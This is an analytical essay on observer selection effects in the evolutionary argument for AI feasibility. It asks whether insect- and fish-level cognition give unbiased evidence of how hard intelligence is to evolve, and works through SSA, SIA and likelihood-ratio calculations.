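# Do early evolutionary waypoints escape observer selection bias?

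## The evolutionary argument for AI and the selection effect that weakens it

Evolution produced human intelligence, including the ability to do mathematics, without foresight. According to the evolutionary argument for AI, engineers with computers should therefore be able to build human-level intelligence too. Versions of this argument go back at least to the 1970s.

The evidence for the evolutionary argument is subject to what philosophers call an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be seen only where observers exist. An observer here is a being able to ask how it evolved, which in practice means a member of a species with human-level intelligence. Every observer therefore belongs to a species in which such intelligence evolved, even if the odds against it were enormous. So the fact that human intelligence evolved on Earth is weak evidence of how hard intelligence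 is to evolve or to build.

One response is to consider minds simpler than ours. Insects and fish appeared hundreds of millions of years before anyone could wonder about them, and their abilities can serve as waypoints, which are levels of animal cognition that evolution reached and that we can use to judge difficulty. Whether early waypoints escape the bias depends on what the original argument claimed, and is less obvious than it looks.

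### Moravec, Chalmers and the question of luck

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1976) observed that biology and technology face the same search problem. The number of designs to try grows exponentially with the number of components, so both have to build subassemblies and then combine them. Moravec concluded that designing something as good as anything found in nature cannot be impossibly difficult. Moravec's favourite comparison was flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people mastered it, and animal brains should give engineers the same confidence about intelligence.

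Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution did so, people can produce AI within centuries. Chalmers supported the second premise by arguing that evolution produced intelligence without using any, so intelligent humans should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers noted that a critic might respond that evolution had supernatural help, a history too complex to duplicate, or "an enormous amount of luck", and so amended both premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who suspects extraordinary luck must now reject the first premise, which Chalmers still found plausible.

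The amendment makes the argument clearer but changes its first premise. There is overwhelming evidence that evolution produced human intelligence, but the amended premise adds that it did so without extraordinary luck. This is a claim about odds, and a single success is poor evidence about odds when nobody exists to report the failures.

### The "non-hard" premise

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, gave the claim about odds a line of its own. Their reconstruction, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, runs roughly as follows:

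1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

It follows that engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before too long. Shulman and Bostrom treat the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. The third requires optimism about human ingenuity, which must be based on something other than evolution. That optimism must also be moderate, because someone who thinks programmers are clever enough to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

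Shulman and Bostrom distinguish a second version of the argument, which says that engineers will soon have computers fast enough to rerun the relevant part of natural selection using genetic algorithms, programs that breed and select candidate solutions. They roughly estimated the computing power this would take. They put the number of neurons in the world's insects at about $10^{24}$, and raised the total to $10^{25}$ to allow for copepods, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, within one year of running time, would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ floating-point operations per second, depending on how detailed the model of a neuron has to be. The most powerful supercomputer at the time could perform $10^{16}$, and they judged that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap. An engineer could skip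 much of evolution's waste, such as the arms race between parasites and immune systems, but they could not say whether that would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

Both versions depend on premise 2, especially the second. The estimate above covers evolution on one planet. If human-level intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, rerunning Earth's history once will almost certainly fail to produce it, and the estimate has to be multiplied by the number of planets needed to get one success.

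### Hard and Non-hard Intelligence

To show what is wrong with inferring premise 2 from premise 1, Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways the world might be. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful and easy to find, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains like ours. Most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path exists. Evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only 1 in $10^{1000}$ planets with life gets there. (The observable universe contains something like $10^{80}$ atoms.)

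Now take the evidence that a civilisation has about itself. Under Non-hard Intelligence, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors. Under Hard Intelligence, every civilisation finds the same. The likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable a piece of evidence is on one hypothesis than on another, is

$$\frac{P(\text{a civilisation finds that it evolved} \mid \text{Non-hard})}{P(\text{a civilisation finds that it evolved} \mid \text{Hard})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

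Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should leave the odds between two hypotheses unchanged. A person who thought Non-hard Intelligence three times as likely as Hard Intelligence before hearing about human evolution should still think so afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point by comparing odds of 1 in 10 with odds of 1 in $10^{1000}$, and notes that observers would see identical evidence in either case.

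The tie depends on the universe being big enough. If the only planets were those within reach of telescopes, odds of 1 in $10^{1000}$ would almost certainly leave the universe without intelligent life, so the existence of even one civilisation would count heavily against Hard Intelligence. But cosmologists take seriously the possibility that the universe is infinite or vastly larger than its visible part, and in a large enough universe intelligent life evolves somewhere on either hypothesis.

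The bias also affects only some traits. Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, describe a naive engineer who sees that both sonar and intelligence evolved on Earth and supposes they are about equally difficult. The inference is sensible for sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, Earth would probably lack it, and people would still be here to notice its absence. If intelligence had not evolved, nobody would be here to notice. Moravec's comparison with flight has the same weakness, since humans could presumably have evolved in a world without bats.

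### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

The calculation above rests on the unstated assumption that one should reason as a typical member of some civilisation. Philosophers disagree about this, and the two leading rules lead to very different conclusions about premise 2.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), one should reason as if drawn at random from all observers in one's reference class, the set of observers among whom one counts oneself. This set might be all humans, all intelligent beings, or only creatures with exactly one's own memories and observations. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Shulman and Bostrom treat SIA as an addition to SSA and call the combination "SIA" for short.

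They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, each alone in a room, with the rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people, each alone in a room, with the rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or contact anyone else. You know all this, and then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

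Take SSA first, with a reference class of everyone in the rooms. Before you learn your room number you have no reason to favour either side, so heads has probability 1/2. On heads, everybody is in one of the first ten rooms. On tails, only ten people in a thousand are, or 1 in 100. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{first ten}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{100}} = \frac{100}{101}$$

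So under SSA you should be about 99% sure of heads.

Someone who accepts SIA starts from a different place. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so merely finding yourself in a room makes tails a hundred times as likely, and heads starts at 1/101. Learning that your room is among the first ten then favours heads by a factor of 100, as before, and the two factors cancel. Another way to see it is to weight each outcome by the number of people in exactly your situation, which is ten either way:

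$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{first ten}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The SSA answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, all of its members are in your situation whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under SIA the choice of class hardly matters. A wider class has more members, which raises the probability of a hypothesis, but your observations make up a smaller share of the class, which lowers the probability by the same amount.

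SSA yields the tie when applied to evolution, because on both hypotheses every member of a reference class such as humans or evolved intelligent beings comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. SIA breaks the tie in favour of Non-hard Intelligence, which would produce about $10^{1000}$ times as many planets with observers like us. A person who began undecided should therefore consider it $10^{1000}$ times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Even if everything else favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

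Two observations limit how strongly SIA favors easy evolution. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and they see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably, observers who arrive late and see no aliens might be rarer. SIA still gives Hard Intelligence almost no probability.

Many people find it suspicious that SIA reaches such a strong conclusion about biology from so little biological evidence. A consequence that looks worse is that anyone who gives any positive probability, however small, to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must, under SIA, become certain of it. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a critical review of the arguments for SIA, finds them flawed or at best inconclusive. For someone who accepts SIA anyway, premise 2 is already close to secure and early waypoints add little. They matter mainly to people who reason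 by SSA, for whom the bare fact that humans evolved is no evidence either way on the premise, so they have to rely on the details of the evolutionary record.

### Waypoints and their dates

Researchers have long compared machines to animals. In a 1976 essay, Moravec ranked nervous systems by size, with about a thousand neurons sufficing for a slug, a million for the fast but stereotyped behaviour of a bee, and a hundred billion for behaviour that suggests near-human intelligence. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) likened the best computer-controlled robots of the time to the simpler invertebrates, and expected a thousandfold increase in computer power to make reptile-like senses and movement possible. The terms "insect-level" and "fish-level" AI make the same kind of comparison. To use such levels to judge evolutionary difficulty, we need to know when they appeared and which of them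 lie in human ancestry.

The earliest dates are the least certain. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) reports only tenuous signs of life in rocks 3.8 to 3.7 billion years old, and abundant signs from 3.5 billion years ago. Molecular clocks, which infer dates from the genetic differences between living species, place the last common ancestor of all present life between 4.33 and 4.09 billion years ago. Eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and make up animals and plants, came much later. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) dates the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes to 1.80–1.67 billion years ago. The eukaryotic cell evolved slowly. Some of its complex features began to form about 3 billion years ago, and the bacterium that became the mitochondrion had probably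 joined by about 2.2 billion years ago.

No fossil preserves the first nerve cell, so researchers have to infer its date from the animal groups that branched off before and after it evolved. In *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024) estimate that the common ancestor of nearly all animals other than sponges lived 587 to 580 million years ago, and that of the bilaterians, animals with a left and a right side, 578 to 568 million years ago. The first nervous systems plausibly evolved around these dates, but rival timescales differ by tens of millions of years. In *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026) compare one that puts the first bilaterians near the start of the Ediacaran period, 635 million years ago, with another that puts them at about 545 million.

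Most of the major animal groups were living in the sea by about 518 million years ago, according to *A long-headed Cambrian soft-bodied vertebrate from the American Great Basin region* (Lerosey-Aubril and Ortega-Hernández, 2024). They included arthropods, the group that now contains insects, spiders and crabs, and a few small, soft-bodied early vertebrates, the first "fish". The paper describes a slightly later vertebrate from Utah that was about three centimetres long, with large eyes and no fins, and was probably a weak swimmer. The age of a group is therefore only an upper limit on the age of its members' abilities, since a trout may do things that no Cambrian fish could.

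Insects originated about 479 million years ago and began to fly about 406 million years ago, according to earlier estimates cited in *Extant thrips diverged in the early tertiary period*. These dates are also somewhat uncertain, because many such estimates rely on *Rhyniognatha*, a pair of jaws from the Early Devonian of Scotland that was regarded for two decades as the oldest known insect. Long, Edgecombe and colleagues (2026) scanned the fossil again for *Morphology of the Devonian mandibulate arthropod Rhyniognatha* and found that it lacks the robust jaw joint typical of winged insects. In round figures, the first mammals are usually dated to between 225 and 180 million years ago, depending on how narrowly one defines them, apes to between 30 and 25 million, and *Homo sapiens* to 300,000.

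| Waypoint | Approximate date | Relation to humans |
|---|---|---|
| First life | 4.3–4.1 billion years ago by molecular clock; abundant traces from 3.5 billion | Ancestor |
| Eukaryotic cells | 1.8–1.7 billion years ago (last common ancestor of living eukaryotes) | Ancestor |
| First nervous systems | Roughly 590–540 million years ago, possibly earlier | Ancestor |
| Cambrian arthropods | By about 518 million years ago | Side branch |
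| Cambrian fish | By about 518 million years ago | Ancestral stage, though the known fossils may be offshoots |
| Insects | About 480 million years ago | Side branch |
| Mammals | 225–180 million years ago | Ancestor |
| Apes | 30–25 million years ago | Ancestor |
| Humans | About 300,000 years ago | The observers themselves |

The first two rows involve no cognition in the ordinary sense, but everything below depends on them. The right-hand column matters as much as the dates, because whether a waypoint escapes the selection effect depends partly on whether people descend from it. Insects and fish usually appear together in this debate as examples of early, simple minds, but people descend from early fish and not from insects.

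The case for early waypoints rests on the gap between the upper rows and the last one. Fish existed more than 500 million years before the first human, and insects are nearly as old. Shulman comes close to the argument in slides that rate octopus, crow and elephant intelligence as relatively easy to evolve from a flatworm-like ancestor, but leaves open that the ancestor's brain architecture was the lucky part. The general reply to the selection effect is that the bias comes from the need for observers, and insect-level or fish-level cognition arose long before there were any, so the record of its evolution should be much less distorted as evidence of how easy it was.

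## When an early waypoint escapes the selection effect

### The argument premise by premise

The reply from early waypoints sets humans aside and asks only about simpler minds. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. Insect-level and fish-level cognition evolved on Earth hundreds of millions of years before any observer existed.
2. The selection effect inflates the apparent odds of an event only if observers depend on that event.
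3. Observers do not depend, in the relevant way, on events so much older than themselves.
4. So the presence of these waypoints on Earth is fair evidence of their odds. If the odds had been tiny, Earth would probably have no insects and no fish.
5. Much of the difficulty of intelligence lies in perceiving the world, steering a body through it and learning from experience, and insects and fish can do all of that.

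If all five are true, a large part of intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce, which makes it easier to believe that intelligence as a whole isn't either.

The argument is appealing for three reasons. It is compatible with the last stretch from ape to human being a fluke, so it doesn't have to explain why only one living species wonders about its origins. The dates behind the first premise are uncertain by tens of millions of years, but that matters little beside a gap of nearly five hundred million. The third premise also sounds like common sense about cause and effect. Evolution has no foresight, as Shulman remarked on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, so the later existence of humans can't have caused Cambrian fish to evolve better brains.

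The third premise is false all the same, at least as a general rule about old events.

### Why age is not enough

The selection effect limits which pasts anyone is around to examine, without changing the past itself, and this limit can apply to events however long ago they happened. Every runner who finishes a marathon passed the ten-kilometre mark hours earlier. Someone who interviews only finishers will therefore learn nothing about how many runners dropped out before that mark, no matter how long ago the finishers passed it. But if the interviewer asks how many of the finishers were wearing a hat at the ten-kilometre mark, the answers will give a fair idea of how common hats were in the whole field, because hats have little to do with finishing.

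The same problem comes up in work on asteroid impacts. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas quotes an example from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall in which humans could evolve only after 10 million years without an impact. Every human observer would then find such a quiet period in the past, whatever the true rate of impacts. Thomas argues that selection effects of this kind are essentially irrelevant to estimating risks, but the example is still useful for judging past innovations. The quiet period would be no better as evidence about the rate of impacts if it had ended a billion years ago.

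Shulman and Bostrom list developments whose rarity the selection effect might conceal: humans, nervous systems, eukaryotic cells, the origin of life, and even the layout of the Solar System and the laws of physics. The bias does not weaken as the items get older. The origin of life is the earliest evolutionary waypoint, yet observers cannot infer its odds from the fact that it happened, since no species can evolve without it.

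The argument therefore needs a different third premise, that observers do not depend on insect-level or fish-level cognition. This change makes the argument respectable, but the new premise is a claim about biology that may hold for one waypoint and not another.

### What sonar shows

The clearest case of an innovation that escapes is the sonar of bats and dolphins. Shulman and Bostrom imagine someone who is evenly divided between two hypotheses. On the first, 1% of planets with observers like us also have animals that echolocate. On the second, 100% do. This person then notices that Earth has bats. Only one observer in a hundred would see that on the first hypothesis, and every observer would on the second, so the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 in favour of common sonar. Someone who began at even odds should end up about 99% confident. (Shulman uses 1% and 90% in the slides, which makes the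 ratio 90 to 1.)

For intelligence itself, which every planet with observers has, the ratio is 1.

The percentages in the sonar example refer to planets with observers, but the difficulty of evolving sonar is better measured by the share of all planets with suitable life on which it appears. The two figures agree if sonar does not affect whether observers evolve. This is plausible, since no human ancestor seems to have needed sonar and human evolution does not obviously depend on bats. For most waypoints, the relation is less clear. A waypoint might make observers more likely to evolve without being necessary.

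### The cases in between

A short calculation covers every case from sonar to intelligence. Let $p$ be the chance that a waypoint evolves on a planet with life. Let $a$ be the chance that observers evolve on a planet with the waypoint, and $b$ the chance that they evolve on a planet without it. The ratio $r = a/b$ is how many times more likely observers are to evolve with the waypoint than without it.

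Among a great many planets with life, a fraction $pa$ will have both the waypoint and observers, and a fraction $(1-p)b$ will have observers without the waypoint. The share of planets with observers that have the waypoint is therefore

$$P(\text{waypoint} \mid \text{observers}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b} = \frac{pr}{pr + 1 - p}$$

where the last step divides top and bottom by $b$.

Suppose a million planets have life, and a hard waypoint evolves on 1% of them, or 10,000 planets. Suppose also that observers evolve on 1 in 1,000 of the planets with the waypoint and on 1 in 10,000 of the rest, so that $r = 10$. Observers then evolve on 10 planets with the waypoint and 99 without it. About 9% of the planets with observers have the waypoint, compared with 1% of all planets with life.

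Now compare two hypotheses about a waypoint. If it is easy, $p = 0.9$. If it is hard, $p = 0.01$.

| How much the waypoint helps observers ($r$) | Planets with observers that have it, if easy | Planets with observers that have it, if hard | Likelihood ratio for "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (irrelevant) | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| 10 | 98.9% | 9.2% | about 11 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50.3% | about 2 |
| Strict prerequisite | 100% | 100% | 1 |

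In the first row, someone who started at even odds would end up 99% confident that the waypoint is easy. Their confidence would reach 92% in the second row and 67% in the third, and stay at 50% in the last. A waypoint can therefore escape the selection effect only partly, and the formula for this does not include age.

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows $p$ or $r$ for any waypoint in the history of life. The calculation also assumes that $r$ is the same on both hypotheses, which could easily be false. If nervous systems are easy to evolve only because most of them are poor designs that lead nowhere, then a typical nervous system contributes less to the evolution of observers on the easy hypothesis than on the hard one. The calculation further assumes that the universe is big enough to contain observers either way, and it treats Earth as a random draw from all the planets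 that have them. Shulman calls this version of SSA "SSA-civs" because it samples civilisations instead of individuals, so a planet with a trillion observers gets the same weight as one with a million.

The formula also assumes that someone chose the waypoint before looking at the record. A naturalist who lists waypoints by surveying living animals will include only things that evolved, which biases the list even if every item on it is irrelevant to observers. For example, we can call a waypoint "insect-level" only because we know that insects evolved. It would be fairer to name abilities, such as finding the way home or learning which flowers hold nectar, and then ask whether anything evolved them.

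For a fixed $r$, the selection effect hides an extremely hard waypoint less well than a moderately hard one. Suppose that a hard waypoint evolves on one planet in a million instead of one in a hundred, and $r$ is still 100. Only about 1 in 10,000 planets with observers would then have the waypoint, so finding it on Earth would favour "easy" by a factor of about 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the selection effect can hide odds of one in a million only if the waypoint makes observers roughly a million times likelier. For odds like the 1 in $10^{1000}$ of Hard Intelligence to be hidden, the waypoint would have to be a strict or nearly strict prerequisite. So a sceptic who thinks that some early waypoint took extraordinary luck has to argue that observers could hardly have arisen without it, not just that it was useful.

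The selection effect can also make a waypoint stronger evidence than it looks. This happens when $r$ is below 1, as it would be if a successful group of animals tended to crowd out the lineages that might have produced observers. With $r = 0.1$ and the same two values of $p$, the likelihood ratio rises from 90 to about 470.

### Fish are ancestors and insects are not

People descend from early fish, but they could have done without many of the features those fish had. Scales, for example, may have contributed nothing to human intelligence. But it is hard to see how evolution could have produced a human brain without first producing one about as capable as a fish's, unless it did so in a single jump. For fish-level cognition on the human line, $r$ is therefore enormous and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The five hundred million years between the first fish and the first person don't weaken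 the selection effect.

A defender might answer that if vertebrates had never appeared, observers could have descended from another lineage, perhaps octopuses. If so, $r$ would be finite for the vertebrate brain in particular. But those observers would also have had ancestors about as clever as fish, so every observer will still find that *level* of intelligence in its ancestry. The more narrowly a waypoint is described, the more easily observers could have evolved without it, and the less its evolution shows about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve in general.

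Insects belong to a side branch, and as far as anyone can tell people could have evolved on a planet where arthropods stayed simple. But the human line must itself have passed through a stage at which its cleverest members were roughly as capable as insects, so observers were bound to find that something on their planet had once reached insect level. They were not bound to find a second lineage that got there and did not lead to them. Shulman and Bostrom's general rule is that the selection effect requires each prerequisite to evolve at least once among the observers' ancestors, but not to evolve again or anywhere else. The evidence therefore comes from the separate lineage, for which $r$ could be close to 1.

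Observers may still depend on a side branch of the family tree. Insects, for example, pollinate many of the plants whose fruit primates eat. A side branch can even hold a strict prerequisite, as photosynthesis is for animals that breathe oxygen. A lineage's position on the tree is therefore only a guide to whether observers depend on it.

Side branches are also limited by where they begin. The last common ancestor of people and insects was also the last common ancestor of people and octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Insects inherited whatever that creature had. Suppose that nervous systems arise on only 1 in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. Every observer would still live on one of those planets, and insects might be common on them. Insects therefore help to estimate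 only the chance $p$ of getting from a worm-like animal to insect-level cognition, given that the worm and everything before it already exist.

Traits that an animal lineage evolved after splitting from ours escape the selection effect, but traits it inherited from our shared ancestors do not. Critics of the evolutionary argument sometimes overlook this distinction and dismiss animals altogether, on the ground that any planet where intelligence evolved would have plenty of offshoots. The distinction also applies to fish. Trout are not human ancestors, since their line split from ours more than 400 million years ago. Any intelligence they have evolved since then is side-branch evidence, but the brain they had at the split is not.

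Of the two standard examples, insects mostly escape the selection effect and fish mostly don't, so an argument that cites them together conflates two different kinds of waypoint. How much this matters depends on which evolutionary steps one suspects required luck. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman judged the selection effect "not that important an issue", partly because people who build computers can skip rare events such as the first cells or the first brains. That reason concerns engineering and doesn't make the evolutionary odds any less uncertain.

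A waypoint that completely escapes the selection effect still supports only part of the conclusion that intelligence is easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom observe that one's total credence in intelligence being hard to evolve is the sum of one's credences in all the particular ways it could be hard. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to intelligence being easy and divides the other 50% equally among five steps, any one of which might have been the improbable one. Ruling out one step raises the chance that intelligence is easy from 50% to about 56%. The increase would be much larger for someone who had assigned nearly all of the other 50% to that step.

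### Waypoints under SIA

All of this follows SSA. SIA, which also counts one's own existence as evidence, changes where the evidence comes from.

If the waypoint makes observers more likely, the easy hypothesis ($p = 0.9$) yields more planets with observers than the hard one ($p = 0.01$). SIA therefore favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of $(0.9r + 0.1)/(0.01r + 0.99)$ before anyone looks at the fossil record. Finding the waypoint then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio already given.

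| $r$ | Factor from existing at all (SIA only) | Factor from finding the waypoint | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 90 |
| 100 | 45 | 2.0 | 90 |
| Strict prerequisite | 90 | 1 | 90 |

The product is always 90 because planets with both the waypoint and observers occur with frequency $pa$, and $a$ cancels when we divide the frequency under one hypothesis by the frequency under the other. Under SIA, the naive engineer, who takes everything on Earth at face value, gets the right answer. The engineer can even take fish brains at face value, although in that case all the evidence comes from the engineer's own existence rather than from the fish.

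For intelligence as a whole, the factor from existence is $10^{1000}$, so another factor of 90 makes almost no difference. Under SSA there is no factor from existence. Shulman notes that the likelihood ratios are then not extreme and that the answer depends on prior credences, which is why anyone who reasons this way relies so heavily on side branches.

SIA has limits, so early waypoints can still provide a little evidence. One limit comes from our late arrival, which would be unusual if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that SIA, combined with our late arrival, might favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence evolves fairly reliably but not always, and usually takes several billion years.

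The absence of any sign of alien intelligence sets another limit. If intelligent life were common, some of it might have colonised the Earth before people evolved, or at least made itself visible. Whatever prevented this is called the Great Filter. One explanation is that intelligence is rare. But SIA favours explanations that put the barrier after the evolution of intelligence, such as travel between stars being practically impossible, because they allow many more observers who see no sign of anyone else. According to Shulman and Bostrom, someone who initially gave such explanations only a 0.1% chance would, under SIA, come to prefer them to any hypothesis on which advanced life is extremely rare.

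Simulations complicate matters further. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, then advanced civilisations might run so many that simulated people with our observations vastly outnumber the original kind. SIA turns even a small initial credence in this into near certainty. The number of observers like us would then depend mainly on how much of the universe's computing material civilisations manage to claim. Once intelligence is common enough for them to claim most of it, making it commoner still adds hardly any observers, and SIA stops pushing. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA can tolerate intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though not so rare that most of the resources go unclaimed. Within that range a likelihood ratio of 90 from a side branch would be worth having again. (The same reasoning favours AI directly, since AI would make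 it easier to produce simulated populations.)

Anyone who accepts SIA must also be certain that the universe is infinite. In an infinite universe, both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence produce infinitely many observers, so the factor of $10^{1000}$, which came from comparing two finite numbers, can't be recovered without a measure, a rule for weighing infinite collections of observers against each other. SSA also needs a measure in such a universe, and physicists and philosophers have not agreed on which to use.

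### Whether ordinary probability is enough

Some people suspect the special rules are the problem. In the forum discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, one contributor argued that anyone who adjusts for observer selection can't stop at evolution, because most people with our experiences would then be living in simulations. The person who posed the question replied that such adjustments should be no different in principle from ordinary Bayesian updating, and that the simulation hypothesis doesn't help anyone predict anything.

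Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, develops the suspicion at length. Burock starts from a well-known thought experiment in which three people in one century and five thousand in a later century each receive an emerald. You have an emerald and don't know which century you live in. SSA gives a probability of 5000/5003 that it is the later one. Burock then replaces the people with green balls. If you are holding a ball that came from either a group of three or a group of five thousand, the sensible probability that it came from the larger group is again 5000/5003. The calculation doesn't depend on observers, so Burock concludes that SSA is just ordinary sampling.

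For waypoints this is largely right. The formula for $P(\text{waypoint} \mid \text{observers})$ is Bayes' theorem applied to a count of planets. A statistician could use it for marathon runners and hats without mentioning anyone's point of view. The waypoint calculation needs only the third-person fact that a planet has a species able to ask how it evolved, so Burock's other objection, that physics cannot represent a first-person fact such as "I observe", does not apply to it.

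In Burock's version of the coin toss, God creates one person in a red jacket if the coin lands heads, and the same person plus a million people in blue jackets if it lands tails. You see that your jacket is red. This is evidence about the coin if you knew only that you would be wearing some jacket, but not if you knew you would be wearing red either way. Fish-level ancestors are like the jacket that was certain to be red, while an insect-level side branch is like a jacket that could have been blue.

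Burock is less convincing against SIA. The argument uses two boxes, one holding a single marble and the other a hundred. If someone picks a box by tossing a coin and then shows you a marble from it, the marble is no evidence about which box was picked. If someone instead draws one marble at random from both boxes together, it very probably came from the box of a hundred. According to Burock, SIA treats the universe like the second case when it is like the first. On this argument, only one universe is actual and you were going to observe yourself in it either way, so "I observe" is a precondition of inquiry and cannot favour one theory over another.

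A follower of SIA will deny that you were going to be there either way, because if almost no planet produces observers, you might well never have existed. Burock anticipates this reply and answers that it ignores the reasonable belief that the actual universe is already settled. But a coin under someone's hand is settled too, and people still revise their odds when they glimpse its edge. The two sides disagree about whether one's own existence is evidence of that kind, and the marble example doesn't resolve the disagreement. Someone who accepts Burock's view will treat waypoints much as a follower of SSA does, making no update on their own existence and applying the usual likelihood ratio to what the record contains.

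Even without the special rules, we still have to say what Earth is a sample of. Burock calls this the indeterminate selection problem. An outcome was selected by an unknown mechanism, and different assumptions about that mechanism give different probabilities. For waypoints, the assumption was that Earth was drawn at random from planets with observers, meaning beings who can ask how they evolved. Slijepcevic (2020), in *Natural Intelligence and Anthropic Reasoning*, disputes this definition, arguing that all organisms are cognitive agents and that bacteria and humans do not differ fundamentally in their capacity to observe. If so, observers are as old as life, and the first premise of the early-waypoint argument is false as stated.

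The bigger consequence is for SSA. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of $10^{19}$ insects alive today, against fewer than $10^{10}$ people. If the reference class includes insects, a milder case than including bacteria, then roughly one member in a billion on a planet like Earth is human. If Non-hard Intelligence is true and other living planets are broadly similar, the proportion across the universe is about the same. If Hard Intelligence is true, nearly all living planets have insects but no intelligent life, and the proportion is lower by a factor of about $10^{1000}$. Finding yourself human would then favour Non-hard Intelligence about as strongly as it does under SIA, and waypoints would add little. Waypoints matter under SSA because the two hypotheses otherwise tie, and that tie depends on leaving insects and fish out of the class.

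## Animal cognition that evolved more than once

Observers must find at least one origin of complex learning on their planet, in their own ancestry, but they need not find a second. Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. Defenders of the evolutionary argument for AI have relied on it from early on, and Shulman and Bostrom say that Moravec relied on it heavily in a 1976 essay. The strength of this evidence depends on how surprising a second origin would be if complex learning were hard to evolve.

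### What a second origin is worth

Suppose that on planets with simple nervous systems, complex learning arises independently $N$ times, and that $N$ follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counting independent events that occur at a fixed average rate. Suppose also that the average is 3 origins per planet if complex learning is easy to evolve and 0.01 if it is hard, so that in the hard case it arises on only about one such planet in a hundred. If the average is $\lambda$, the chance of no origin is $e^{-\lambda}$ and the chance of exactly one is $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$.

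Observers exist only where $N$ is at least 1. Among those planets, the share with a second origin is

$$P(N \geq 2 \mid N \geq 1) = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda} - \lambda e^{-\lambda}}{1 - e^{-\lambda}}$$

The probability of a second origin is 84.3% if complex learning is easy and 0.50% if it is hard, so a second origin favours "easy" by about 170 to 1.

That figure assumes that a planet with four clever lineages is no more likely to produce observers than a planet with one. It seems more natural to give every origin its own small chance of leading to observers. A planet with two origins then has about twice the chance of a planet with one, and we have to weight each planet by its number of origins:

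$$P(N = n \mid \text{observers}) = \frac{n}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{n}}{n!} = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{n-1}}{(n-1)!}$$

The right-hand side is the original Poisson distribution shifted up by one, so observers should expect their own lineage plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, with the same average as on any planet. The chance of at least one other is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, which is 95.0% if complex learning is easy and 1.0% if it is hard, a ratio of about 95 to 1.

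The ratio falls because the weighting doubles the chance of a second origin under the hard hypothesis, from 0.5% to 1%, whereas under the easy hypothesis that chance started at 84% and had little room to rise. A biologist who picked a planet at random from all those with simple nervous systems, and found complex learning there, would get the same lower ratio, 95 to 1. So in this model, observers who set aside their own lineage can treat the rest of their planet as an unbiased sample.

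The ratio rises quickly with more origins, and finding two besides the observers' own would favour "easy" by about 16,000 to 1. But convergence is much better for ruling out extraordinary luck than for measuring ordinary difficulty. If the rival hypothesis gave an average of 1 origin per planet instead of 0.01, finding a second origin would favour the average of 3 by only 1.5 to 1.

The model also assumes that a simple nervous system already exists and that the later origins are independent of one another. To use real animals as evidence, we therefore need to know what they inherited.

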